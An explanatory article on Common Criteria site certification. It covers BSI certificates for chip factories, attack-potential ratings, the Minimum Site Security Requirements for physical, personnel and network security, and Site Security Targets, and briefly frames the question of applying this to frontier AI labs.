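# Common Criteria site certification, and whether it could certify the security of frontier AI labs

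## What is site certification, and why certify a place instead of a product?

Site certification is a procedure under the Common Criteria (CC), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Most CC evaluations end in a certificate for a product, such as a passport chip or a firewall. A site certificate instead covers a place, such as a chip factory, a smartcard plant, or an office where programmers write card software. An independent testing company inspects the site, and a certification body reviews the inspection and issues the certificate. Manufacturers can then cite the certificate in the evaluation of any product that passed through the site.

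Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, from its German name) is one of the bodies that issue such certificates. A recent one, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), is valid until 2 June 2028 and covers a wafer foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The certificate lists no chips, only the factory's name, the stage of production it handles ("IC Manufacturing", where IC means integrated circuit) and six codes, such as ALC_DVS.2, for the requirements the factory met.

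Companies that train large AI models also have something others want to copy, so site certification might suit them too. To judge that, it helps to know what certification does for the chip makers who first wanted it.

### How the Common Criteria treat a product

The manufacturer of an electronic passport chip must first define exactly what the testing company will examine, which is called the target of evaluation (TOE). The definition is usually narrower than a buyer would guess. For example, one entry in BSI's *Current certificates according to CC* covers a few chip models at "design step S12" with firmware 80.311.04.1. A TOE like that excludes the passport booklet, the border guard's passport reader and, strictly speaking, the next firmware version.

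The manufacturer then writes a security target, which sets out the threats to the chip and two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements cover what the chip must do, such as encrypt its memory or shut down when someone tampers with the supply voltage. Assurance requirements cover how closely someone must check all this, including which design documents to read, how much to test and how hard to attack. Chip makers commonly start from a shared template called a protection profile. The trade association Eurosmart developed the latest one for security chips, and BSI certified it, according to Eurosmart's March announcement, *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026).

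Assurance requirements come in seven ready-made bundles called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). DIN's *Information technology* (2007), the German standards institute's printing of an earlier edition, names them, from EAL1, "functionally tested", through EAL4, "methodically designed, tested, and reviewed", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". A higher number means that evaluators checked the chip more rigorously, not that it has more defences, though people often read it that way. A plus sign, as in the "EAL 5+" common on signature cards, means that the manufacturer added individual requirements from outside the bundle.

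The evaluator, a licensed testing company, reads the documents, tests the chip and tries to break it. The certification body (BSI in Germany) supervises the evaluator and issues the certificate. This supervision matters because the manufacturer hires the evaluator.

### Attack potential

No chip withstands every attack, so a certificate is of little use unless it states how much attack the chip withstands. The CEM, the companion volume that tells evaluators how to apply the Common Criteria, handles this with a rating called attack potential. An evaluator who finds a way into a chip scores the attack on five factors:

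- elapsed time, from days to many months;
- expertise, from a layman to several specialists in different fields;
- knowledge of the product, from the public data sheet to the confidential layout;
- access, meaning how long the attacker needs the chip and how many samples the attack uses up;
- equipment, from an ordinary PC to instruments built for the purpose.

The evaluator gives each factor points and adds them up. The total puts the attack into a band: basic, enhanced-basic, moderate, high, or beyond high. Extracting a key over a weekend with a cheap oscilloscope and published information scores low. An attack scores high if it takes a team months of work with a focused ion beam (a machine that can cut and rewire the microscopic tracks on a chip) and ruins dozens of samples.

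AVA_VAN is the standard's code for vulnerability analysis, which has five levels. Passport chips usually have to meet the highest, AVA_VAN.5, where the evaluator assumes an attacker with high attack potential and searches for attacks. A pass means the evaluator found no attack that such an attacker could carry out. An attack that requires greater attack potential may exist, and the evaluator may even know of one.

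The third factor, knowledge, depends on security at the factory. An attack that needs the chip's confidential layout earns points for the difficulty of obtaining it. If a production employee has already sold the layout, the attack loses those points and drops towards a lower band, even though the chip is unchanged. Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), the guidance document that sets out the procedure, requires a site's operator to state the level of attack potential that the site's protections can withstand. This level must be at least as high as the product's AVA_VAN level.

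### Why evaluators visit workplaces

An evaluator's laboratory receives some sample chips and many documents. The evaluator can learn a lot about the design from these, but not whether the millions of chips sold later will match the samples, or who else has a copy of the documents. BSI, which edited the Common Criteria guidance, gives examples of what can go wrong at a workplace: a paid hacker copies design files over the network, an employee who knows the source code well alters it, a cleaner steals confidential papers, or an engineer makes an honest mistake in the design. Two of these are thefts of information, which an evaluator can't detect by examining the product because they leave no mark on the chip.

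The standard therefore has a class of assurance requirements for the life cycle of the product, coded ALC. The guidance works through seven families within it:

- **ALC_CMC**, configuration management capabilities: how the manufacturer labels versions and controls changes to them.
- **ALC_CMS**, configuration management scope: which items that system has to track, such as source code, design documents and tools.
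- **ALC_DVS**, development security: the physical, personnel, procedural and other measures that protect the product while people are making it.
- **ALC_DEL**, delivery: how the product reaches the customer without anyone swapping or altering it.
- **ALC_LCD**, life-cycle definition: the manufacturer's model of the phases of work and of who answers for each.
- **ALC_TAT**, tools and techniques: the compilers, design software and coding rules in use.
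- **ALC_FLR**, flaw remediation: how the manufacturer takes in reports of flaws and sends out corrections.

The digit after a family name shows how demanding the requirement is, so ALC_DVS.2 requires more than ALC_DVS.1. The Dresden foundry's certificate covers every family except flaw remediation. That omission seems reasonable for a factory that has little contact with passport holders.

This grouping was fairly new in 2007. In the edition that DIN printed, configuration management and delivery still had their own classes, and ALC had only four families. The next version of the standard moved both into ALC. Nearly everything an evaluator had to check at a workplace was then under one heading, which made it much easier to imagine checking it separately.

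### Where a passport chip comes from

A chip is developed and made in several workplaces. Programmers write the operating system in one office and engineers design the circuit in another, often for different companies. The finished layout then goes as a data file to a mask shop, which makes the photomasks. A photomask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and the factory shines light through it to print that layer onto silicon.

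One such mask shop is in Dresden, a joint venture of GlobalFoundries and Toppan Photomasks. According to BSI's *Advanced Mask Technology Center GmbH & Co KG*, the staff process design data, generate the mask data, make the masks, and later clean and repair masks that customers send back. All the security-relevant work happens in the production building, which houses the clean room and the customers' data. The connected office building holds none of that data. A mask shop like this one works for many chip makers, so someone who steals from it may steal from all of them.

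The masks go from the mask shop to the wafer foundry, which builds hundreds or thousands of chips at once on a disc of silicon. A foundry can be large. BSI's *GlobalFoundries Singapore Pte. Ltd* (2024) lists four factory buildings and five outbuildings under one certificate. Test houses then probe each chip on the wafer and often write the first serial numbers or keys into it. After that, an assembly plant saws the wafer apart and mounts the chips in modules.

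Later in production, one site can handle several steps. BSI's *Linxens Germany GmbH, Manfred-von-Ardenne-Ring 12, 01099 Dresden, Germany* (2025) covers a company that does electrical testing, module assembly and packaging for passports and identity cards. BSI classes the site as one for producing inlays (the thin layers that hold the chip and antenna) and loading the card's operating system. A plant then makes the finished document. BSI's *Bundesdruckerei (bdr) manufacturing site* (2024) covers one such plant, a Berlin factory for electronic passports, identity cards and residence permits. The last step before use is personalisation, in which someone writes the holder's data and individual keys into the chip.

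Even that leaves out some places, such as a laboratory in Munich that BSI labels a "Failure Analysis and Reverse Engineering Site". According to BSI's *Fraunhofer EMFT, Institut für Elektronische Mikrosysteme und Festkörper-Technologien* (2024), the laboratory has no direct part in developing the product. It analyses chips, so its staff presumably learn a good deal about them, and its certificate has the same six codes as the Dresden foundry's.

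The Common Criteria guidance describes a production chain of "a dozen or more sites, located all across the world", which is realistic for a smartcard.

### Sixty audits or six

Suppose that ten products share six sites. If each product evaluation stands alone, an evaluator has to visit every site for every product:

10 products × 6 sites = 60 audits.

If auditors visit each site once and all ten evaluations rely on the result, six audits are enough, which cuts travel by nine tenths. In general, *p* products at *s* shared sites need *p* × *s* audits without reuse and *s* with it, so reuse saves *s* × (*p* − 1) audits. The fraction saved is 1 − 1/*p*, which grows with the number of products and doesn't depend on the number of sites.

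The real saving is smaller. Certificates typically expire after about two years, so if the ten evaluations stretch over four years, the six audits become twelve. Few products use all six sites, and if each used four, the starting figure would be 40 audits instead of 60. Some repeat audits were also avoidable without site certification, since a manufacturer with one building and one evaluator could already reuse results from one product to the next, as the Common Criteria guidance acknowledges. Finally, each product's evaluator must still check that the certified sites fit together into one sound chain.

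The figure of sixty is most accurate for shared sites. Manufacturers that use the same mask shop hire different evaluators, who answer to certification bodies in different countries. Without a certificate that all of them can use, each team inspects the mask shop separately and asks much the same questions. Changing sites also leads to more audits. The guidance gives the example of a manufacturer that moves testing from Cologne to Berlin. With site certificates, Berlin needs one audit instead of a separate one for every product tested there.

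### Why BSI wanted it

BSI led the project to develop a procedure based on this arithmetic. It worked with several evaluation companies and tested the method in trial evaluations. The guidance appeared in October 2007 as a supporting document to the Common Criteria. BSI said it was responding to "increasing demand" from manufacturers who wanted "to avoid unnecessary evaluation efforts". It promised that the procedure would save time and money, which might in turn improve the market for Common Criteria certificates.

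BSI's main example is a product under certification in Australia whose production sites are spread around the world. Visiting them all would send a single Australian evaluator on what BSI calls "an extensive world tour". BSI proposes that the certification body nearest to each site handle that site and that the Australians combine the results.

The Common Criteria guidance contains no argument that certified sites will be safer. BSI says it does not intend to change the general content of the criteria. A site certification may use only requirements from the ALC class, or new ones related to it, and a product evaluation would have applied these at the same site anyway. When BSI discusses assurance, its concern is that a product assembled from separately certified pieces might get less assurance than it would from one evaluation of the whole.

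Site certification assumes that demanding requirements for workplaces already exist and that customers already insist on them, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow the method. Certification lets a site show compliance once and reuse the result, even if the requirements are weak.

BSI's web page *Site certification* still gives reuse in later product certifications as the typical aim. It also says that a site's operator can apply by itself, which suits a mask shop or test house that has many customers and no product of its own to certify.

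### How many sites, and where

For March 2020 there is a full count. BSI's *Deutsche IT-Sicherheitszertifikate* (2020), a catalogue of certified products, protection profiles and sites, lists 39 site certificates, all issued since March 2018 and valid for two years, plus an entry for a later amendment to one of them. By location they divide as follows:

| Country or territory | Certificates |
|---|---|
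| Taiwan | 9 |
| Germany | 5 |
| Netherlands, Singapore | 4 each |
| China, South Korea | 3 each |
| Thailand | 2 |
| Austria, Belgium, France, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland | 1 each |

Of the 39 entries, 24 were for sites in Asia, only five for sites in Germany, and none for sites in the United States. BSI, a German agency, was therefore vouching mainly for places under other governments. There were slightly fewer than 39 distinct sites because some, such as the German development centre of the card maker Giesecke+Devrient, appear twice. BSI did not sort the entries by type, but the names are mostly those of chip factories and companies that test and package chips, with a handful of development offices in places like Leuven and Warsaw.

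BSI numbers its site certificates in sequence, so the serial numbers allow a rough guess at how many are valid now. The Berlin passport factory received number 273 in July 2024 and the Dresden foundry has number 344, a difference of about 70 in roughly the lifetime of one certificate. In March 2020 the 39 valid certificates came from a run of 64 numbers. If that proportion has held, somewhere in the forties would be valid now. The geography has probably not shifted much, since at least seven of ten certificates that BSI issued between January and April 2025 went to sites in Taiwan or South Korea.

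Other countries also certify sites. In November 2025, France's cybersecurity agency signed a report on two chip factories of the Hua Hong group in Wuxi, China (ANSSI, 2025). In the Netherlands, a private certification body, TrustCB, accepts semiconductor fabs, design centres, firmware and software offices, personalisation and test facilities, and data centres for certification.

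## What must a site do to pass?

Of the six codes on the Dresden foundry's certificate, ALC_DVS.2 is the one that covers walls, guards, staff and networks. It is the higher of two levels in the development-security family. The lower level, ALC_DVS.1, requires a manufacturer to describe every measure needed to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the product's design and implementation during development and production. ALC_DVS.2 also requires the manufacturer to explain why those measures are strong enough. For a passport chip, they must withstand an attacker with high attack potential.

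The CEM breaks the evaluator's job into numbered steps called work units, and ALC_DVS.1 has three. First, the evaluator checks that the manufacturer's documents cover all the necessary measures. Second, the evaluator checks the policies on which information must stay secret, which material must be protected from tampering, and which staff may see or change either. Third, the evaluator visits the site and looks for evidence that people there do what the documents describe. ALC_DVS.2 adds a fourth work unit, in which the evaluator checks the justification.

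The gap between the levels is smaller than it sounds, because the evaluator must judge at both whether the measures suffice. ALC_DVS.2 adds a requirement that the site justify them. For example, a software office that relies on a steel door and a badge reader only has to describe them under ALC_DVS.1, but under ALC_DVS.2 it must also explain why they are enough against a skilled and well-equipped team.

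### What counts as enough

The CEM contains no minimum measures, so each evaluator has to decide how thick a wall or how thorough a background check is enough. *Experience with the JIL document*, an undated slide presentation, describes an early attempt to fix this. An industry working group drew up a list called the Minimum Site Security Requirements (MSSR) so that laboratories and national schemes would all mean the same thing by "sufficient". Audits would then cost about the same everywhere, and one laboratory could more easily reuse another's results. The list became mandatory for smartcard evaluations on 1 July 2013, for a two-year trial. The presenter had only recently started to apply it, so the benefits on the slides are expected, not observed. The slides also note that a document of about 60 pages gives evaluators more to check and may oblige manufacturers to pay for new measures.

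The list has grown since then. Version 3.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (MSSR, 2023) runs to more than 75 pages. The library is a collection of guidance that certification bodies in several European countries, including France and Germany, publish together. Card makers and evaluation companies helped write the MSSR. Two links in it still point to the internal network of Infineon, a German chip maker, so some of the text seems to have come from a company's own rulebook.

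The European Union has its own edition for the EUCC, its certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Version 1.1 of that edition, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, takes its text from the library's version 3.0. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) replaced it with version 2 for certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025. The Commission gave general reasons for the update, such as new technology and new threats. ENISA also offers manufacturers a checklist to fill in before an audit. Its web page for the EU edition, *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), describes the checklist as matched to a draft of version 2. The details below come from the library's version 3.1 of December 2023, and the EU's version 2 may differ.

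Version 3.1 has "trial use" status for smartcards and for "hardware devices with security boxes", a category that includes payment terminals and the tachographs in lorries. It also serves as guidance for site certification. The evaluator doesn't have to visit every factory that makes the ordinary transistors and memory chips in a payment terminal, but the visits must cover the places where people develop the terminal, assemble it and load its first keys, plus any others that a protection profile names.

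### How one control is built

The MSSR divides site security into controls. A control is a set of measures with a common purpose, such as keeping intruders out or making sure that people who leave the company give back its property. Each control has an objective, policies and security measures, and some have examples. The control on physical entry shows how much freedom a site has with each part:

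| Part | In the control on physical entry | May a site depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Only authorised staff can get into secure areas | No, if the control applies to the site at all |
| Policies | Written access rules, which also cover visitors, contractors, cleaners and firefighters | No |
| Security measures | Log every attempt to enter; use two-factor checks in high-security areas | Yes, with a justification |
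| Examples | A badge with a PIN or a fingerprint; full-height turnstiles | Yes, freely |

A site may replace an expected measure with another if it shows the evaluator clear evidence that the substitute provides the same level of security. Suppose a small laboratory that six people may enter is expected to have strong authentication at its door, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a badge and a PIN. The company could propose using a badge alone and posting a guard who knows all six faces. The evaluator would then decide whether the site still meets the objective. A site can also leave out a whole control that doesn't apply. For example, a software office with no loading bay can leave out the rules on lorries.

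The wording of the rules adds a second scale of strictness. "Shall" marks a rule that allows no deviation, and "should" marks a preferred option that a site can decline if it justifies its choice. These definitions don't quite fit the structure in the table, because many security measures use "shall", yet a site may replace any of them with justification. The evaluator presumably settles such cases by judgement.

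A pass therefore tells a customer that an evaluator found the objectives met. It doesn't tell the customer that the site has turnstiles.

### Assets, including the rubbish

A site must identify its assets and give each one an owner, meaning a manager who is responsible for protecting it, whoever holds the legal title. The most important asset is the product, in whatever form it takes at each stage of production, such as a layout file in the design office, a photomask in the mask shop, or a wafer in the foundry. The Joint Interpretation Library also lists less obvious assets, including alarm codes, design tools, and penetration test results, which a thief could use to find weaknesses in the chip.

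The site then has to classify its information. The levels must match those that evaluators use for knowledge of the product, one of the five factors in the attack potential rating.

| Level | Who has the information | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | None |
| Restricted | The manufacturer, and partners who have signed a non-disclosure agreement | Encrypted on portable media |
| Sensitive | Particular teams within the manufacturer | Need to know |
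| Critical | A few named individuals | Two people present; no remote access |
| Very critical | As above, for the design databases of modern chips | Two people present; no remote access |

The "very critical" level exists because a modern chip design fills huge databases and is of little use without specialised tools. Stealing a usable copy would take so much time and effort that someone would probably notice, even if an insider helped.

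Matching the levels keeps the product's rating accurate. An attack earns points for needing the confidential layout, but those points are justified only if the design office, the mask shop and every other place with a copy restrict access to a few people. A site that treats the layout as ordinary company paperwork would undermine the chip's rating, even if it never tested the chip.

For critical and very critical material, the MSSR recommends the two-person rule, under which nobody can access or handle the material unless two authorised people are present. A lone employee who wants to steal a photomask would then need an accomplice, but the rule doesn't stop two employees from stealing it together. The MSSR also tells sites to consider collusion when they divide up duties, but it doesn't prescribe a remedy.

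Scrap counts as an asset at every stage of production. A chip that fails its electrical test still carries the circuit layout, and an attacker could practise on it. A site must destroy rejected material so thoroughly that no one can use the remains, and it should be able to trace every piece. For example, if a wafer holds 1,000 chips and the plant ships 940, the destruction records should account for the other 60.

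The MSSR gives detailed examples of how to destroy sensitive material. A rolling mill shreds wafers and chips, cutting each edge of every chip three times. Staff etch the pattern off old photomasks or shred them, and a camera records the destruction. Confidential paper goes through a shredder that leaves strips no larger than 0.78 by 11 millimetres. A site may use other methods, but the examples give an evaluator something to compare them with. The MSSR also warns that individually harmless documents waiting in a bin for disposal may be sensitive when taken together.

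### Staff, from hiring to leaving

Walls and shredders don't stop an employee with a valid badge, so a site may give access only to trustworthy people. It should run background checks on job candidates and contractors before they start, with the depth of each check depending on the material the person will handle. The example checks are modest: looking for gaps and forgeries in the application, contacting the references and asking for a criminal record certificate.

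All of this must comply with local law, so the same requirement can produce different checks in different countries. Employers in Germany and Taiwan can't legally find out exactly the same things about an applicant, and the certificate doesn't show the difference. The Joint Interpretation Library also doesn't include repeat checks in its personnel rules. Staff should have security training every year, but the rules don't oblige the employer to recheck someone who has gone into debt since being hired. Monitoring fills part of this gap. The site must have a policy for detecting irregular behaviour, within local law, and should analyse the logs from secure areas and networks.

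Every employment contract must include a confidentiality clause that still applies after the job ends. Outsiders with access, including the evaluator and the certification body, sign a non-disclosure agreement instead.

When people leave, they must return everything that belongs to the company, and the site must cancel their badges and accounts without delay. If the company suspends or dismisses someone for misconduct, it must cancel their access immediately and tell the Security Manager, who is responsible for security at the site and should report to top management. The same rules apply to internal transfers. For example, an engineer who moves from chip design to marketing must return the design files and loses access to the design area.

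Several other rules limit what one person can do alone. The employee who sets access rights in the computer shouldn't also issue the badges. System administrators shouldn't be able to access the logs of their own activity, and someone else should check those logs at least once a month. On networks that need protection, one person alone must not be able to open a data channel into or out of a secure zone.

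### Two layers and a stopwatch

To protect against intruders, a site must have at least a detection layer, which raises the alarm, and a stop layer, which delays them. The detection layer can be a fence with vibration sensors, an infrared curtain, cameras that react to motion, or a guard post staffed day and night. The stop layer can be a wall of concrete, brick, or plasterboard with a steel plate more than three millimetres thick. Windows in the stop layer need bars or burglar-resistant glass.

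Neither layer is much use without the other. An alarm on an open field summons guards to an empty building, and a strong wall that nobody watches only determines how long the burglary takes. The Joint Interpretation Library therefore has a rule about time: a site should provide evidence that the stop layer resists for longer than the supporting forces need to react. If *R* is the resistance of the stop layer, *v* the time it takes to verify the alarm and *t* the guards' travel time, the condition is

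*R* > *v* + *t*.

The figures below are invented. Both sites have the same wall.

| Minutes (invented) | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Security centre verifies the alarm (*v*) | 1 | 2 |
| Guards reach the building (*t*) | 4 | 12 |
| Total reaction time | 5 | 14 |
| Stop layer resists (*R*) | 8 | 8 |
| Margin | 3 | −6 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The guards at site A arrive three minutes before the intruder would get through the wall, but those at site B arrive six minutes after the intruder is inside. Site B could fix this by building a stop layer that resists for more than 14 minutes. It could also post guards five minutes away, which would cut the reaction time to seven minutes and make the existing wall sufficient.

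*R* is the resistance of the weakest way in, because an intruder can choose where to attack. If site A has a ventilation duct whose cover takes three minutes to unscrew, its *R* falls from eight minutes to three, and it fails. The MSSR therefore requires protection for every opening, including air-conditioning and cable ducts, and suggests welded metal grids.

The calculation also assumes that the alarm goes off before the intruder starts on the wall. If site A's only sensors were inside the building, the alarm wouldn't sound until the intruder broke through at minute eight. The guards would arrive at minute 13, so the intruder would have five minutes with the wafers. A sensor on a fence some distance out gives the guards more time than the formula includes, because the intruder also has to cross the ground between the fence and the wall.

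This rule leaves a lot to judgement. It is a "should", so a site can propose something else and justify it. It sets no minimum time, so a wall that takes one minute to break through would be enough if guards were always 30 seconds away. It also doesn't specify the intruder's tools, and the same wall may resist a crowbar for much longer than a power saw. Two evaluators who assume different tools could reach different results for the same building.

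### When a login can replace a wall

Some sites never handle the product in physical form. A team that writes card software, for example, may work entirely on files stored elsewhere. If staff at a site have only logical access to electronic data, the Joint Interpretation Library allows the stop layer to be logical too. Its example is a development network with strong access credentials and no product data on local storage. A burglar who breaks into such an office finds no source code there and can't log in to reach it.

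The exception covers only the stop layer, so the office still needs a way to detect intruders. The data also still needs physical protection, because the servers and firewalls of a development network must be in premises as secure as the development area. A logical stop layer therefore moves the physical problem to the server room, which matters for model weights because they are also stored on servers. The timing rule is hard to apply to a logical stop layer, because the control includes no method for working out how long one will hold. A wall takes some number of minutes to break through, but a password may hold forever or fail at once if the intruder finds it written down.

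A product's own defences can sometimes provide part or all of the stop layer. Late in production, for example, a chip may have its defences switched on, so that someone who steals it can't read its contents.

### Doors, visitors and lorries

Employees must request access in writing or through an electronic system. The people responsible, typically the employee's manager, the owner of the area and the Security Manager, must approve the request. The site must log every attempt to enter. Where it needs a complete record of who was inside, it must install an automatic mantrap, a small space with a door at each end that lets people through one at a time. Nobody may take photographs or make recordings without permission.

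Visitors need an approved reason to come and should show official photo identification. The site should record whom they met, why they came, and when they arrived and left. They wear a badge, have an escort at all times and follow a route that keeps restricted work out of sight. Cleaners, suppliers and customers may not work unsupervised in security areas unless they have gone through the same procedures as staff. This rule addresses one of BSI's examples of what can go wrong, a cleaner stealing confidential papers.

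Deliveries are hard to secure because a lorry driver has to get close to the goods. Drivers must not be able to enter the rest of the building from the loading area. The outer door should be locked when the inner one is open, and cameras must record what is loaded and unloaded. The site should keep a list of approved drivers and vehicles, and only those on the list may enter.

A site's walls don't protect goods in transit, so the manufacturer must control the whole journey from the first development area to the customer, and the recipient must be able to tell whether anyone has opened the shipment. In the Joint Interpretation Library's examples, two people ride in a locked van with satellite tracking and no other cargo. The chips travel in sealed boxes with unpredictable seal numbers, and someone stays with the boxes except when they are locked in an aircraft. The sender should separately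 give the recipient the seal numbers, the number of pieces and the driver's name, preferably encrypted.

Chips that already protect themselves don't need these security measures during transport, provided that the recipient can be certain where the shipment came from. Their self-protection removes most of the value of stealing them, and the remaining danger is that someone swaps them for fakes.

### Networks

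Guards can't stop a thief who copies a layout over the network, so a site must also separate its development network from other networks. The separation can be physical, with dedicated cables and equipment, or virtual, on shared equipment, but both need firewalls. Only devices that the manufacturer controls may connect to the development network, and it must not have wireless access. Staff shouldn't have administrator rights on the machines they use. Nobody outside the development area should be able to open the product's source files, including colleagues elsewhere in the company.

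One example is a terminal with a screen, keyboard and mouse but no other input or output. Engineers can read the design on it but can't copy it to a memory stick. They could still photograph the screen, which is one reason for the ban on cameras.

Systems that hold sensitive or more highly classified material must run in an isolated computing environment that isn't shared with other work. Read plainly, this rule excludes an ordinary public cloud, where many customers share the same machines, though the Joint Interpretation Library doesn't discuss cloud computing in this control. Data should enter and leave through a drop box, a transfer point in a buffer zone between the networks. Portable media with classified data must be encrypted, and backups need the same protection as the originals.

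Parts of this material are dated. The encryption example refers to what BSI required in 2012, and the sample password rule is at least eight characters and a change about every 90 days. A site that followed such examples exactly could satisfy a cautious auditor and still be an easy target for a capable hacker. Other rules partly protect against this. The site has to defend its network against logical attacks with up-to-date, commercial-grade technology, and under ALC_DVS.2 it has to argue that its measures as a whole are sufficient against an attacker with high attack potential. That argument depends heavily on the evaluator's knowledge of current attacks.

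### Working from home

An engineer's home office has no sensor fence or guard. Remote work is also where the MSSR has changed most visibly. The section called "Mobile computing and teleworking" in ENISA's version 1.1 became "High-Secure Remote Work" in the library's version 3.1.

Under the new section, employees may work at home with restricted information according to normal company rules. They may never work there with critical or very critical information. For sensitive information, which lies in between, the manufacturer must approve the location and use one of these arrangements:

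- **Remote machine.** The employee's laptop shows a picture of a computer at the secure site and stores no product data.
- **Offline machine.** The laptop holds encrypted product data but never connects to a network at home. It connects only when the employee brings it to the secure site.
- **Physical components.** The employee takes home a sample, such as a development chip, and protects it there.

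Each arrangement has its own list of compulsory measures. An employee with an offline laptop must lock it in a cabinet or safe after work and lock the login token in a different place. Nobody outside may be able to see the screen. After a burglary, the company must assume that the burglar hid a camera in the room or tampered with the laptop, and it must have a procedure for recovering from that.

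These measures would fail the timing rule for buildings. Detection at home can be as simple as an employee regularly inspecting the room, which might reveal a break-in only a day later, after the burglar has opened the cabinet. The Joint Interpretation Library nevertheless expects overall security to be comparable with the main site's, arguing that a single machine with limited access is easier to protect than a whole network. This is convincing for the remote machine, which has nothing on it to steal, but less so for the offline machine, whose security depends on the encryption and on the employee locking the cabinet. The security of a physical sample depends on the chip's own protections.

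The document also contradicts itself on remote access. One paragraph on networks permits remote access to sensitive information from a specially secured company laptop, but another, a page later, prohibits remote access to any network that handles sensitive information. The prohibition may be left over from before the rules on remote work were rewritten. A manufacturer that lets its programmers work from home would be wise to agree on the interpretation with its evaluator before the audit.

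### When something goes wrong

The MSSR distinguishes events from incidents. An event is a sign that someone may have broken a security rule or that a safeguard may have failed, such as someone trying a badge on the wrong door at night. An incident is one or more events with a significant probability of harming the business and its information security. The distinction helps a site avoid treating every forgotten PIN as an attack, but someone has to investigate events to find out which are incidents.

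ENISA's version 1.1 has a separate chapter on incidents, with one part on reporting events and weaknesses and another on managing incidents and learning from them. Related duties appear throughout the library's version 3.1. Sites should record all significant incidents and analyse attempts at unauthorised entry. They must respond at once if something happens to a shipment. Annual training should cover lessons from past incidents, and employees who break the rules should face a formal disciplinary process.

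Access control, cameras, logs and backups must keep working through an emergency such as a fire or flood. Otherwise an attacker could set off the fire alarm, wait for the building to empty and walk in through doors that had failed open.

### Why an ISO 27001 certificate isn't enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard requires an organisation to assess its risks, decide what to do about each one and keep the results under review. The Joint Interpretation Library states that such a certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to pass a Common Criteria evaluation, even though the MSSR has the same structure as the 2013 edition of ISO 27001.

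The document doesn't give reasons for this sentence, but the rest of it makes them fairly clear. A manufacturer doesn't need an ISO certificate because it may organise its security documents however it likes. It can use documents written for ISO 27001 or ones that follow the MSSR chapter by chapter, as long as the measures protect the product.

ISO 27001 certification isn't sufficient because it concerns how an organisation manages its own risks, and the organisation decides which of them it can accept. Under ALC_DVS.2, the product's security target fixes the strength of the attacker, and a site can't choose a weaker one to save money. For example, a test house that works for several chip makers might throw faulty chips into a locked skip. It may have assessed the risk and accepted it because the scrap is worth nothing to the test house. But the scrap contains the chip makers' layouts, so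 an evaluator who found the skip would want to see the chips shredded or a very good justification for not shredding them.

ISO 27001 and the MSSR also differ on availability, meaning whether systems and information are there when people need them. ISO 27001 treats it as one of three basic aims, alongside confidentiality and integrity. The MSSR mostly covers confidentiality and integrity, and requires availability mainly for security systems such as alarms and access control. A foundry that stops production for a week because of a power cut can still pass if the alarms stayed on and nobody gained unauthorized access to the wafers.

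An ISO certificate still saves work. A company that has one will already have an asset list, a risk assessment, access rules and internal audits, all of which an evaluator needs to see. If the certificate covers a large company and only one department works on chips, the company can keep its general documents and add a separate one for that department. This would cover things an ordinary office doesn't need to document, such as how strong the walls are and what happens to scrap.

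## How is a site evaluated, and what does its certificate say?

The operator of a site applies to a certification body and hires an evaluator. In Germany, site applicants follow the same scheme rules as product applicants, BSI's *Product certification IT security certification scheme Common Criteria CC*. The Common Criteria guidance sets out the procedure as a flowchart, which comes down to five steps:

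1. The operator decides what the site includes.
2. The operator writes a Site Security Target (SST), which states the site's boundary, the threats it faces and the requirements it claims to meet.
3. The evaluator examines the SST, the site's documents and the site itself.
4. The evaluator reports to the certification body.
5. The certification body issues a certificate and a certification report.

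If the evaluation fails, the operator can rewrite the SST, redraw the boundary or give up. Suppose a chip plant fails because anyone can walk into its test building. The operator could fit better doors, or it could exclude the test building and certify the rest. That certificate would be accurate but would cover less, so anyone who relies on a site certificate has to find out where the boundary runs.

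### Drawing the boundary

An operator can define almost any workplace as a site, such as one floor, a whole factory, several factories in different places, or one department of a company. The SST must state the site's physical and logical boundaries. The physical boundary is a list of addresses, with the buildings or floors at each. The logical boundary is the site's role in making a product, such as testing chips but not designing them.

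A site's boundaries don't always follow buildings or ownership. The Singapore site that BSI (2024) certified for GlobalFoundries includes three factories that make wafers, but only the third and fourth floors of another, where staff process mask data and analyse faulty chips. GlobalFoundries also co-owns the mask shop next to its Dresden foundry, but BSI (2023) certified the mask shop as a separate site, with a different expiry date.

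The evaluator checks that the site's name isn't misleading. If a company has only the third floor of a building evaluated, the site's name must show that.

### What goes into a Site Security Target

An SST has seven parts. The criteria for checking them form a separate class, called AST, with one family for each part:

| Part of the SST | What the operator writes | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
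| Introduction (AST_INT) | The site's name, addresses, organisations and work | The name and the longer description agree |
| Conformance claims (AST_CCL) | The edition of the Common Criteria, the requirements claimed and the level of attack potential | The claims match the rest of the SST |
| Security problem definition (AST_SPD) | Threats to counter and policies to enforce | Each threat has an attacker, an asset and a harmful action |
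| Security objectives (AST_OBJ) | What the site must achieve | The objectives cover every threat and policy |
| Extended components definition (AST_ECD) | Any requirements the operator has invented | They are necessary and testable |
| Security requirements (AST_REQ) | The ALC requirements the site claims to meet | They cover every objective and include the compulsory minimum |
| Site summary specification (AST_SSS) | How the site meets the requirements, and where the evidence is | The summary agrees with the evidence |

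The guidance's four examples of what can go wrong at a workplace are its sample threats, and each has these three elements:

| Attacker or cause | Asset | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| A paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment | Confidential design files | Copies them remotely from the site's network |
| A malicious employee who knows the source code very well but has few other security skills | Source code | Alters it |
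| A cleaner | Design information or source code | Steals it |
| A well-meaning employee | The detailed design | Makes a mistake in it |

The description of the attacker affects which defences are enough. For example, a locked cabinet stops most cleaners, but not a programmer who opens the source code every day for work.

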